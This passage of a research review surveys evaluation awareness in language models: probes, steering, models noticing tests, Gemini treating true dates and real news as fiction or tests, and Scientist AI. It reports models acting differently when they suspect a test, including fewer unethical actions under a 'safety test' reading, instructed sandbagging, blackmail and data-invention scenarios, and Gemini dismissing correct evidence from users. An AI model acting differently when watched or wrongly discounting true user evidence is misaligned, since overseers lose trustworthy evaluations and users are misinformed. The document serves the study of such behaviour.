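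The probe's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length, and 0.598 for the number of special characters. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best layer using the same dataset, so 0.816 is probably somewhat too high, but the gap over these controls is large. The probe also classified 81 to 100 percent of the prompts in three of four sets of deception tests as tests. In the fourth set, whose prompts are short and resemble real situations, it classified 37 percent as tests.

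A probe with an AUROC of about 0.8 is still too inaccurate to judge an individual prompt. If the scores are normally distributed, it can catch about 73 percent of tests while wrongly flagging 27 percent of ordinary prompts. When 1 prompt in 100 is a test, fewer than 3 percent of the flagged prompts will be tests.

#### Format and context

Benchmarks are full of multiple-choice questions and rigid instructions, while people chatting with an assistant write more casually. A probe could therefore separate benchmark prompts from real conversations by format alone, even with controls for length and punctuation.

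*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) addresses this by varying format and context independently. Its data include tests written in casual language, and real users' requests that a language model had rewritten to look like benchmark questions. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which summarises this line of work, ordinary probes mainly tracked format. Probes built from paired data that varied the two independently recovered some information about context.

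Fiction would require the same precaution. News reports and stories differ in vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation, so a probe built from ordinary examples of each would probably detect style. A researcher testing whether a model treats a future-dated news report as true would have to build the probe from true and invented reports in the same style.

#### The effect of model size

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claims that this signal grows with model size according to a power law. It covers 15 post-trained models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and measures the signal by how far each model's best AUROC is from 0.5. The trend depends on some choices about the data. The Qwen models didn't follow it, and the researchers left them out, citing possible contamination with benchmark data. Gemma 3 27B was an outlier,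 and changing the template that formats a conversation changed the result for GPT-OSS 20B.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2, and found no such law. He also asked each model directly whether the same prompts were tests. The table shows eight of his 11 models.

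| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 50.8% |

With 400 prompts, each AUROC has a sampling error of roughly 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain the decline in the Gemma family. The highest score came from a model with 1 billion parameters, which did no better than guessing when asked and gave a usable answer only 60 percent of the time.

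Manek checked whether the models had memorised the prompts and found no sign of it. He suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, because the signal peaked in their earliest layers. There is a simpler explanation for Qwen 2.5 14B, whose signal peaked in the first of 48 layers. Manek recorded activations before each layer had combined information from different tokens, so the first layer's activations contain only the separate tokens. A probe trained on them amounts to a weighted word count and can't have detected any understanding of the prompt as a whole.

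Both studies measure how easily a probe separates two groups of prompts, not how well a model recognises tests, and neither includes a causal test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model it covers, regardless of size, and includes a control with random probes. There is therefore good evidence for some signal, but only weak evidence that it grows steadily with model size.

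Models of different sizes may use different cues even if the strength of the signal doesn't change. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. Below 5 billion parameters, format and artificial-looking details made up over 90 percent of the stated reasons. Near 12 billion, that share fell to about 60 percent, and about 35 percent concerned the prompt's purpose or a benchmark the model remembered. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

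### A representation of historical periods

For future-dated prompts, knowing whether a model represents when a text was written would be more useful. An, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Time Travel Engine*, using base and post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 14B and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They divided English and Chinese history into Old, Middle, Early Modern and Modern periods. For each period, they averaged activations from historical texts and from answers the model wrote while playing someone from that time. In the Qwen base model, the activations from those answers formed a smooth curve in chronological order in both languages.

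An and colleagues also tested this causally by steering the model towards a historical period while it wrote. When asked how to live a good life, the steered model answered in Early Modern English that one should "seeke vertue". The model also predicted held-out historical texts better when steered towards their period.

To check whether knowledge changed along with style, they dated the people and things mentioned in the answers. With their best method, 26 percent of these came from after the target period and 61 percent from that period or earlier. A simpler method, which used a single direction for each period, gave 34 and 36 percent. Neither pair adds up to 100 percent, probably because some answers contained nothing that could be dated. A model can therefore leak less later knowledge partly by mentioning fewer specific things.

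An and colleagues then removed the main components of writing style from the directions. In the Qwen base model, average leakage fell from 19 to 17 percent, but leakage rose for the Old period. In Gemma, leakage generally rose. Period and style are therefore hard to separate in these models, at least for distant history.

Directions from English texts also shifted answers to Chinese prompts, which is the main evidence that the two languages share a representation of time. But the transfer was fragile. When An and colleagues rotated one language's single directions to align with the other's, leakage in the Qwen base model reached 70 percent.

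This work doesn't show whether a model represents 2031 as later than 2023, because its Modern period runs from 1700 to the present and it includes no future dates. English will probably change little in eight years, so a future-dated page would lack most of the stylistic cues that distinguish Shakespeare's time from ours. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) reports experiments on smaller components that respond to time. Removing them had more effect than amplifying them, and amplification didn't consistently override the model's existing point of reference in time.

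### Turning internal states into text

Probes can only detect what a researcher has chosen to look for. Newer tools aim to describe activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. A researcher could give such an oracle the activation from the end of the 2031 article and ask what kind of document it comes from. The question goes only to the oracle, so it can't change how the original model processed the article.

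But the oracle can introduce errors of its own. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's written confidence may not reflect the uncertainty in its activations.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a different tool, which turns an activation into a paragraph of text. A second component tries to rebuild the activation from that text, so the text has to preserve information about the activation. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to the abstract of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported these findings.

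*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that the decoded text indicated the model had inferred it was being tested on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, and in under 1 percent of real conversations. The difference is in the expected direction, but the programming tasks and the conversations also differ in subject and format. The commentary adds that the decoded explanations can contain false claims and depend on which layer the researcher reads.

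All of these uses concern tests. No known study has used an oracle or an autoencoder to find out whether a model treats a document as fiction, a forecast or a factual report.

#### A check against a known signal

To evaluate such tools, a researcher needs to know what the model has recognised. Donnelly and colleagues tried to make this visible by training Qwen 3.5 27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises a test, while never mentioning the test in words. The sign appeared in nearly all answers to two sets of exam-style questions and in 15 percent of answers to real users' messages. The rate fell below 1 percent on every set when the system prompt stated that the interaction was not a test, but merely mentioning deployment had little effect.

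They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded just before the model began reasoning. They built every tool on the original model, so none could have learned what the sign meant. Across four sets of prompts, the best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.66, and an activation oracle reached 0.63. The highest median, 0.72, came from the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes more likely later. On one set, none of these three did reliably better than guessing.

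Prompt format confounded the measurement even here. In one benchmark, every prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97.

The sign is also an imperfect label. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had said the question looked like an exam, but not on prompts where that model had suspected the user's intentions. Some of the tools' apparent errors may therefore be cases where the model recognised a test but did not print the sign.

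### Whether the signal affects behaviour

Steering experiments give mixed results on whether these directions control what a model does. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Telling it in the prompt that it was in deployment recovered 83 percent of the loss, but steering with their probe recovered less than 5 percent. They also tried steering with individual features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more specific components, and the best feature recovered 25 percent. But a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22 percent, so a recovery of that size doesn't have to involve any belief about tests.

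Singh and Chaudhary measured how often they could change a model's answer from "evaluation" to "deployment". Steering alone changed the answer for 27 percent of prompts on average, rewriting the prompt for 48 percent, and both together for about 70 percent. These are causal effects on the model's classification, not on how it behaves when it isn't asked to classify the prompt. Rewriting also replaces wording typical of tests with wording typical of real use, so it changes the evidence as well as how the model interprets it.

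Donnelly and colleagues obtained stronger effects with a direction from earlier work, which contrasts prompts that openly describe a test with prompts that describe real use. The same direction was among their ten probes, so its value for detection and for control can be compared:

| Prompts | AUROC for detecting the sign | Sign without steering | Steered towards "test" | Steered towards "deployment" |
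|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' messages (WildChat) | 0.48 | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.49 | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Triggers | 0.44 | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| Reasoning questions (BBH) | 0.93 | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |

On three sets, the direction was useless for detecting the sign, but steering along it greatly changed how often the sign appeared. On BBH, the benchmark with the two telltale opening words, the direction detected the sign very well, but steering towards "test" had no effect. The direction that can make a model treat its input as a test may therefore differ from the one along which its activations vary when it recognises a test without steering.

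For the article dated 2031, this means that a successful steering experiment wouldn't validate a fiction probe, and a high AUROC wouldn't show that the model's interpretation of the article affects what it writes. A researcher could test both the probe's validity and this effect by building a direction from true and invented reports in matched style. The probe's score should then predict the ratio of reporting credits to scene openings across many articles, and steering along the direction should change that ratio more than steering along random directions of the same length.

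## Deployed assistants that take the present for fiction or a test

A model may assign a low probability even to a true statement, such as today's date, because companies release models months after their training data ends and people keep using them long after that. Google's Gemini assistants have repeatedly treated true dates and real news as mistakes, fiction, forgeries or tests.

Unlike most experiments on improbable prompts, these cases have a clear correct reading, because the prompts are meant to describe the real world. But Gemini has gone through extensive post-training, so text prediction may explain only part of its behavior.

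### Gemini and the current date

In early 2025, users reported that Gemini 2.5 mistook the current year for 2024. In *Time craziness from the past*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes telling the model that it was March 29, 2025. The model kept giving the date as May 2024, placed the user in a hypothetical future, and called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical". In a post from the following month, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model was working on a script that contained dates in 2025, which it attributed in its reasoning to a faulty clock on the user's machine. When questioned, the model apologised and retracted the remark about the clock, but then described April 3, 2025 as "only about a year from now".

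In the best-known case, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, the day before its release. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model's pre-training data ended in 2024. Karpathy told it the date and showed it news articles, images and search results as proof. The model replied that they were all fake and pointed out details that supposedly proved it. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the news, accepted the date and apologised.

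This is roughly how a reader who weighs sources should treat articles it is given and search results it finds itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the year is 2025, and that someone trying to trick it would supply convincing articles half the time. The articles then only double the odds, to 1 to 500. If that person could tamper with the model's own search results in 1 case in 10,000, search results that match the articles raise the odds to 20 to 1.

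It is strange for an assistant to start with long odds against the year being 2025, because people can only use a released model after its training data ends. An assistant that took its own situation into account should expect the date to be later than anything in its data, probably by a year or so. Such long odds make sense only for a predictor of documents collected up to 2024.

After the release, others reported similar behaviour with search switched on. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a long review of the model, cites one user's report that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of programming sessions and sometimes doubted web search results. In February 2026 another user asked Gemini 3 Pro several ordinary questions about current events and read its displayed reasoning. The reasoning described real search results as satire, simulated, or part of an invented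 scenario. In one case, the prompt gave the correct date, and the reasoning treated this as a further sign that somebody was testing the model. The final answers were nearly always reasonable.

We can't tell from these reports how common the mistake is, because they don't include the total number of conversations. People post the conversations that surprise them, and once Gemini was famous for this mistake, more users probably went looking for it. Users also usually see only a summary of a model's reasoning, which can make a possibility the model mentioned once read like a conclusion.

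### Possible causes

Google doesn't seem to have explained these cases publicly. At least four explanations are possible, and they could all be partly right.

One explanation is that a model whose data ends in 2024 has read about 2025 almost entirely in forecasts, plans and fiction. This follows directly from the theory of conditioning and fits the earlier finding that text-davinci-002 often called articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022. If this is right, the base model should make the same mistake. But every assistant has a training cutoff, and most of the known complaints are about Gemini, so something else about Gemini's training probably matters too.

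Another possible cause is reward training in artificial settings, where developers give models many exercises with invented companies, simulated tools and automatic scoring. There, a model that treats its input as artificial is usually right. If the habit carries over to real use, the model should suspect tests even in conversations that never mention a date, and the suspicion should grow as this training continues. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes models as becoming more aware of their situation as they become more capable, and studies how reasoning about that situation emerges.

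Developers also train assistants to resist commands that an attacker hides in a web page or file. A model that has learned to distrust outside text might also doubt surprising facts it finds there. If so, it should be more suspicious of search results than of the user's own statements. The opposite happened in Karpathy's conversation, although the later reports of models doubting search results fit this explanation somewhat better.

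According to the review, Karpathy guessed that he had an early version of Gemini with "a stale system prompt". If those hidden instructions gave an old date, the model had a good reason to reject the one Karpathy gave. This can't explain the February case, where the date in the prompt was correct.

| Explanation | Would the base model do it? | Would it happen without a late date? | Would a correct date in the system prompt help? |
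|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 known mostly from forecasts and fiction | yes | no | perhaps not |
| Reward training in artificial settings | no | yes | perhaps not |
| Resistance to planted instructions | no | yes, with outside text | somewhat |
| Outdated system prompt | no | no | yes |

The first two explanations together fit the reports best. A date after the training cutoff makes the text look unreal to the model, and reward training makes the model likely to explain this as a test. No published experiment seems to separate the two effects. Researchers could take the version of Olmo 3 from each training stage, give each one the same real articles published after the cutoff, and see at which stage the doubts appear.

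### How often assistants mention a test

The Gemini reports describe single conversations, but researchers and companies have measured evaluation awareness across thousands of them. As Donnelly and colleagues note, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models, when asked, can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use at rates well above chance. A model may not make this distinction when nobody asks, so most newer figures count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test.

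The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this in simulated research work at an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI researchers compared six models in a safety test with the same models in real use, using anonymised records from the programming tool Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the rates from that study. Donnelly and colleagues measured the ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B on 15 test sets and on real users' messages.

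| Models | Source | Rate in tests | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Souly and colleagues | 26.5% without reasoning, 36.3% with | not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | Souly and colleagues | 12.7% without reasoning, 17.1% with | not measured |
| Six models in Codex | Infobae | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Donnelly and colleagues | 0–29.5% | 9.5% |

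The rows aren't comparable because each study used different tasks and counted different remarks. The Qwen figures cover only suspicions that somebody is evaluating the model. They exclude remarks that a prompt looked like an exam question, which Qwen made in 34.5 to 44.5 percent of cases on three standard question sets and 7.5 percent of real messages.

The last column is the closest measured equivalent of the Gemini cases, since it covers real situations that a model took for tests. These false alarms are common. A model with the lowest test rate of the six Codex models and the highest real-use rate would remark on being evaluated only 2.4 times as often in tests as in real use. Qwen suspected an evaluation more often in real messages than on nine of the 15 test sets. But some of those suspicions may have been right, since the real messages come from a public collection in which many users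 were trying to break a chatbot's rules.

Researchers often describe such rates as a lower bound. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely few remarks about testing in its experiments and warns that models may recognise a test without saying so. In the UK institute's comparison, Opus 4.6 made fewer unprompted remarks than Opus 4.5 but recognised tests more often when asked, which also suggests that remarks undercount recognition. But the rate is a lower bound only if the remarks counted are genuine signs of awareness. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), an automated scanner flagged signs of awareness in several companies' models. People who read the flagged transcripts judged every one from a model other than Claude to be a false alarm or ambiguous.

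Anthropic has started to report a different measure for its Claude models, based on their internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect recognition of a test to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a good objection, because a safety score means something different in each case. The measure also depends on tools that can produce false descriptions.

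Other recent reports find an effect in the same direction but give less detail about its size. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

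### Making the test more realistic

A company that wants a model to treat a test as real work has the same problem as a prompter who wants it to treat an invented page as genuine. Souly and colleagues show how much disguise can achieve. They started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions. Petri sometimes gave the tested model suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. To build a more realistic version, they recorded the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends to Anthropic's servers, and copied its tools and working habits.

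They then separated two things that could reveal a test. To check the *environment*, meaning the tools and simulated user, they took summaries of real programming sessions at the institute and ran the same tasks through their simulation. Each model saw a real session and a simulated one, and had to pick out the test. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than chance, picking the real session more often than the simulated one. The real sessions all came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model had produced the simulated sessions it judged. Differences in style could therefore have helped the other models tell the two apart, which makes their failure more striking.

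The *task* was harder to disguise. When Souly and colleagues used scenarios with an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model they tested rated the simulation as more like a test than real programming work. Few real users give an assistant such a task, so the task itself is evidence of a test, however realistic the simulation is.

Realism still lowered the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested in these scenarios for every model that Souly and colleagues compared. This result probably overstates the new simulation's advantage a little. The model running the test can retry when the tested model mentions being tested, and the researchers counted only the last attempt. They did this for both versions, but a version that is better at reaching an attempt without remarks may not be better at avoiding recognition to the same degree.

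OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness as a threat to its tests. Infobae's account of it adds that stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool results, synthetic data and conveniently placed obstacles, so an environment that seems realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Even simulations based on real conversations can fail this way if the invented tool results contradict each other. This is some evidence for the prediction by Hubinger and colleagues that hiding a prompt from a capable model would be difficult. But the evidence comes from a company describing its own models, and the company doesn't have to show how much of the change comes from better inference and how much from training on similar tests.

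### What the model takes the test to be for

You can't predict what a model will do next just from knowing that it recognises a situation as artificial. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, used a safety test that measured whether models respect warnings they come across during a long task. All six models did worse in the test than in comparable real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae.

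The models often guessed wrong about what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they inferred that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8 percent when they inferred that it measured resistance to planted instructions, presumably because they then treated the warning as an attack and ignored it. To find out whether the guess caused the behaviour, Hsu and Arnesen changed the prompt. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming the incorrect one substantially lowered it.

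This is better evidence than the correlation alone and gives some support to the third explanation of the Gemini cases. Training against planted instructions can make a model reject something genuine. But the test and real situations were only approximately matched, so part of the gap may come from harder tasks.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar in Gemini, using three public sets of tests. In one, the model has to complete a clinic's patient records before an audit, and the only way to reach 100 percent is to invent data. In another, it has to guess a number between 1 and 1,024 in 15 tries, using hints that are wrong 30 percent of the time, but the answer is in a file it could open. In the third, an AI about to be deleted can save itself by blackmailing an employee.

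The team had access to Gemini's complete reasoning, which makes this stronger evidence than the summaries that users see. A second model sorted the reasoning by what Gemini took the situation to be:

| Gemini's reading | Unethical actions, compared with its average |
|---|---|
| A trap or an attempt to provoke a violation | fewer |
| A safety test | fewer |
| A puzzle or test of ability | more |
| A simulation or role-play | more |

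"Fiction" and "test" are both unintended readings of an improbable prompt, but they led to opposite behaviour. Gemini's reasoning did not always fit the table. In one run it called the situation "a classic AI ethics test", manipulated the data anyway, and praised the "incredibly clever puzzle". The team says it has no evidence that the readings caused the behaviour. A model that was already going to take the shortcut might produce the puzzle reading as an excuse, though the team thinks this is unlikely because the tests score actions, not reasons.

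A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that the effect varies a lot between models. peralice began a task that had a tempting shortcut with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". This reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but Fable 5.1 only went from 57 to 53 percent. Hsu and Arnesen found that merely mentioning an evaluation had no effect. The difference may be that peralice's sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures. Repeating the experiment with "a benchmark that measures running time" would show whether the mention of a test or the hint about its purpose changed the behaviour. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

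The evidence from other studies is also mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which this had at most small effects on open models' answers. For its main case studies, Anthropic tries to reduce the problem by selecting audit transcripts in which the model doesn't mention a test, but says this is far from enough.

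### Whether an assistant is still a conditioned predictor

How much this behavior tells us about text prediction depends on what post-training does. According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah's persona selection model, an assistant is still largely a predictor of what one character would say. Gemini's remarks about fiction would then come from the same inference a base model makes about where a text came from. On the opposing view, reward training produces a system that selects outputs for their results, and it makes whatever guesses about a prompt's source were rewarded in training.

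For one common kind of reward training, the two views partly coincide. The developer rewards good outputs but penalises the model for moving away from the model it started as. If π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of output *y* given prompt *x*, *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and β is small, the trained model is nearly the starting model conditioned on answering correctly.

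This could explain why Gemini's answers were mostly right despite its odd reasoning. Suppose the starting model takes a genuine article from 2025 for fiction 90 percent of the time, and answers correctly in 80 percent of those cases and in every case where it takes the article for news. Conditioning on a correct answer gives fiction a probability of

0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1) = 88 percent.

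The training has barely changed the reading, because a wrong reading that rarely spoils the answer costs very little reward.

An assistant could still stop resembling its base model, because the same network handles every task and a way of reading prompts can become a general habit. Suppose a habit of treating tasks as puzzles doubles the chance of success on each task. If training works like conditioning on success, succeeding at one task doubles the odds of the habit, and succeeding at ten different tasks with independent results raises them by a factor of 1,024. The assistant's reading of a prompt then depends mostly on what succeeded in training and only slightly on how often people write such texts. Outsiders don't know how much training has changed Gemini in this way.

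Donnelly and colleagues' experiment with the section sign offers some support for the predictor view. They first trained Qwen on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models print the sign during tests. After this training alone, Qwen could print the sign on prompts it took for tests. In the finished model, a system prompt that identified it as an X100 raised the rate of printing the sign on one set of multiple-choice safety questions from 0.5 to 18.9 percent. A predictor that has read about a character should behave this way when the prompt casts it as that character. But before further training suppressed such reasoning, the model also reasoned at length about whether it should print the sign, which looks at least as much like following a rule as like predicting a character. The further training also rewarded the sign directly, so the documents don't fully explain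 the final rates.

The evidence against the simple version of the predictor view is stronger. When van Adrichem and colleagues tested what year models say it is, the answers varied before post-training, as expected from a predictor of undated text, but settled on a single year afterward. Text prediction also doesn't easily explain the difference between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Both received the same added sentence, so any difference in how they interpreted it must come from their training or ability. If they share a base model, post-training is the likely cause.

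Assistants probably inherit many of their possible readings of a prompt from pre-training, and post-training seems to change how likely each one is. How often assistants take the present for fiction or a test is therefore weak evidence of how often base models do. A base model also has less basis for treating a prompt as a test of its own conduct, since most of its training documents aren't tests of AI systems. That may change as more transcripts of such tests appear on the web and enter training data.

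The date cases apply somewhat better to base models, because a base model trained up to 2024 has the same gap in its data. They suggest that a model can conclude that text from the year after its cutoff was made up, even when the text is true and well supported. Gemini usually gave the right answer despite this mistake, because it treated the present as a hypothetical scenario and took the facts from its search results. A model asked for a research paper from 2050 has no search results to copy, so it would have to infer the paper's contents from a world that it doesn't take to be real.

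## Proposals to condition on facts instead of texts

Whatever a user types into a text predictor is evidence only that somebody wrote it. Another proposal is to change the system so that a user can assert that alignment is solved and ask what follows. Such a system would have no reason to infer that the assertion came from a novel, because the user would be supplying a fact instead of a text that somebody wrote.

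The most developed proposal of this kind is *Scientist AI*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes it as a world model that produces causal explanations of the available data, combined with an inference machine that uses those explanations to estimate the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*. LawZero, the research organisation building the system, has since published more technical detail.

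### Separating truth from testimony

Scientist AI takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and outputs the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* points out that a language model given the same sentence instead outputs probabilities for the words that might follow it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a step called contextualization, in which software converts every source into two kinds of records before training. A *factual observation* records a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven result. A *communication act* records that a certain source said something at a certain time, and most ordinary text would be treated this way. For example, Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth is false, but it is true that he wrote it (Fornasiere,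 Richardson and colleagues, *The Scientist AI*). If somebody filled the web with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, the records would accurately show who makes that claim.

The source and date labels described earlier also record where a text came from, but Scientist AI adds a variable for the claim itself, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. Whenever a record shows that somebody claimed *x*, the system must include "*x* is true" among the possible causes of the record. One component, the Explainer, proposes this and other hidden causes, and another, the Predictor, estimates their probabilities. Training adjusts these estimates so that the hidden causes help explain the records.

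Bengio and colleagues expect hidden facts that each explain many observations to be central to the best explanations of a large dataset. For example, if laboratories in 30 countries report that a drug lowers blood pressure, the fact that the drug works would explain all 30 reports, while 30 unrelated mistakes would each need a separate explanation.

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior

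P(y | x, D),

where *D* is the set of records, *x* is the condition and *y* is the statement in question. The prior behind it favours causal models with short descriptions.

### One query in two systems

Suppose a user asks, "Given that alignment is solved, what was the method?" A text predictor might receive this as the opening "Researchers have solved alignment. The method was". If it infers that these words most likely come from fiction, it continues with a method that a novelist might invent. Even if it infers that they come from a true report, it predicts what the reporter would write, which may be a one-paragraph summary.

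In Scientist AI, the user enters "alignment is solved" in the syntax reserved for facts. This removes every possible world in which the statement is false, including those in which somebody merely announced a solution. But the Predictor can judge only statements that are true or false, so another component has to propose candidate methods. For each candidate *M*, the Predictor estimates the probability that *M* solved alignment. It can do this directly, or the Explainer can suggest hidden facts that matter, such as whether a certain proof is valid. The system then draws truth values for those facts *K* times and averages the results:

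Q(M | solved) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ Q(M | solved, zₖ),

where *zₖ* is the *k*-th set of truth values.

The condition contributes less here than it seems to. "*M* solved alignment" can be true only if alignment is solved, so

P(M solved alignment | alignment is solved) = P(M solved alignment) / P(alignment is solved).

The denominator, the probability of the condition, is the same for every candidate. If two methods start at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000, and the condition has a probability of 1 in 1,000, they rise to 10 and 2 percent, and their order stays the same. The user could have ranked them without the improbable condition. The condition might still guide the search for candidates, but the system needs a component that can generate the right method.

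The user could also reverse the query and ask how likely it is that alignment is solved, given that a certain headline appeared. With a text predictor, researchers have to infer that probability from samples and probes.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting the public ask LawZero's system only about facts, and not about how an agent, such as an expert, would behave. This rule would exclude the central request in Hubinger and colleagues' proposal, which asks what alignment researchers will write in 2050.

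### Observing and intervening

Learning that an event happened changes beliefs about its causes. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, if we know that we will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. *Intervening* means setting something by assumption, regardless of what would normally cause it. If we bury a chest ourselves today and dig it up tomorrow, the discovery is not evidence about what was in the ground yesterday. The probability of *y* given that we observe *x* is written P(y | x), and the probability of *y* given that we intervene to set *x* is written P(y | do(x)).

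Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show what happens when a model confuses the two. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from recordings of the expert. When the model watches the expert open box 1, it can be certain that the prize is there. Now suppose the model chooses a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain of winning whichever box it picks. The correct calculations are

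P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1,

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2.

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. They illustrate it with an imagined chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own sentence as evidence that they are. Janus describes something similar in GPT-3, where a mistake by the model becomes evidence about what kind of story it is writing.

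Prompts raise the same issue because the user chooses them. Ortega and colleagues note that choosing a goal to condition on is an action, so treating the goal as an observation can give a model false information about its situation. Somebody who types a headline about alignment being solved hasn't learned anything about alignment. But treating the headline as an intervention wouldn't help the user either, because the model would infer that somebody had inserted it into the world as it is, and would predict today's research.

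In a small causal diagram, a headline announcing that alignment has been solved can have several causes. Researchers can find a method that solves alignment, which leads to the headline. A secret AI can also solve alignment, or it can fake the headline. Novelists and people writing prompts can produce the headline too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers find an alignment method with probability 1 in 10,000 and that a secret AI exists with probability 1 in 1,000. If the AI exists, it solves alignment 1 percent of the time and fakes the headline 10 percent of the time. A real solution always produces the headline, and novelists and prompters produce it with probability 1 in 100.

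| What the user supplies | Researchers found a method | A secret AI exists |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| The headline, as an observation | 1% | 1% |
| "Alignment is solved", as an observation | 91% | 9% |
| "Alignment is solved", as an intervention | 0.01% | 0.1% |

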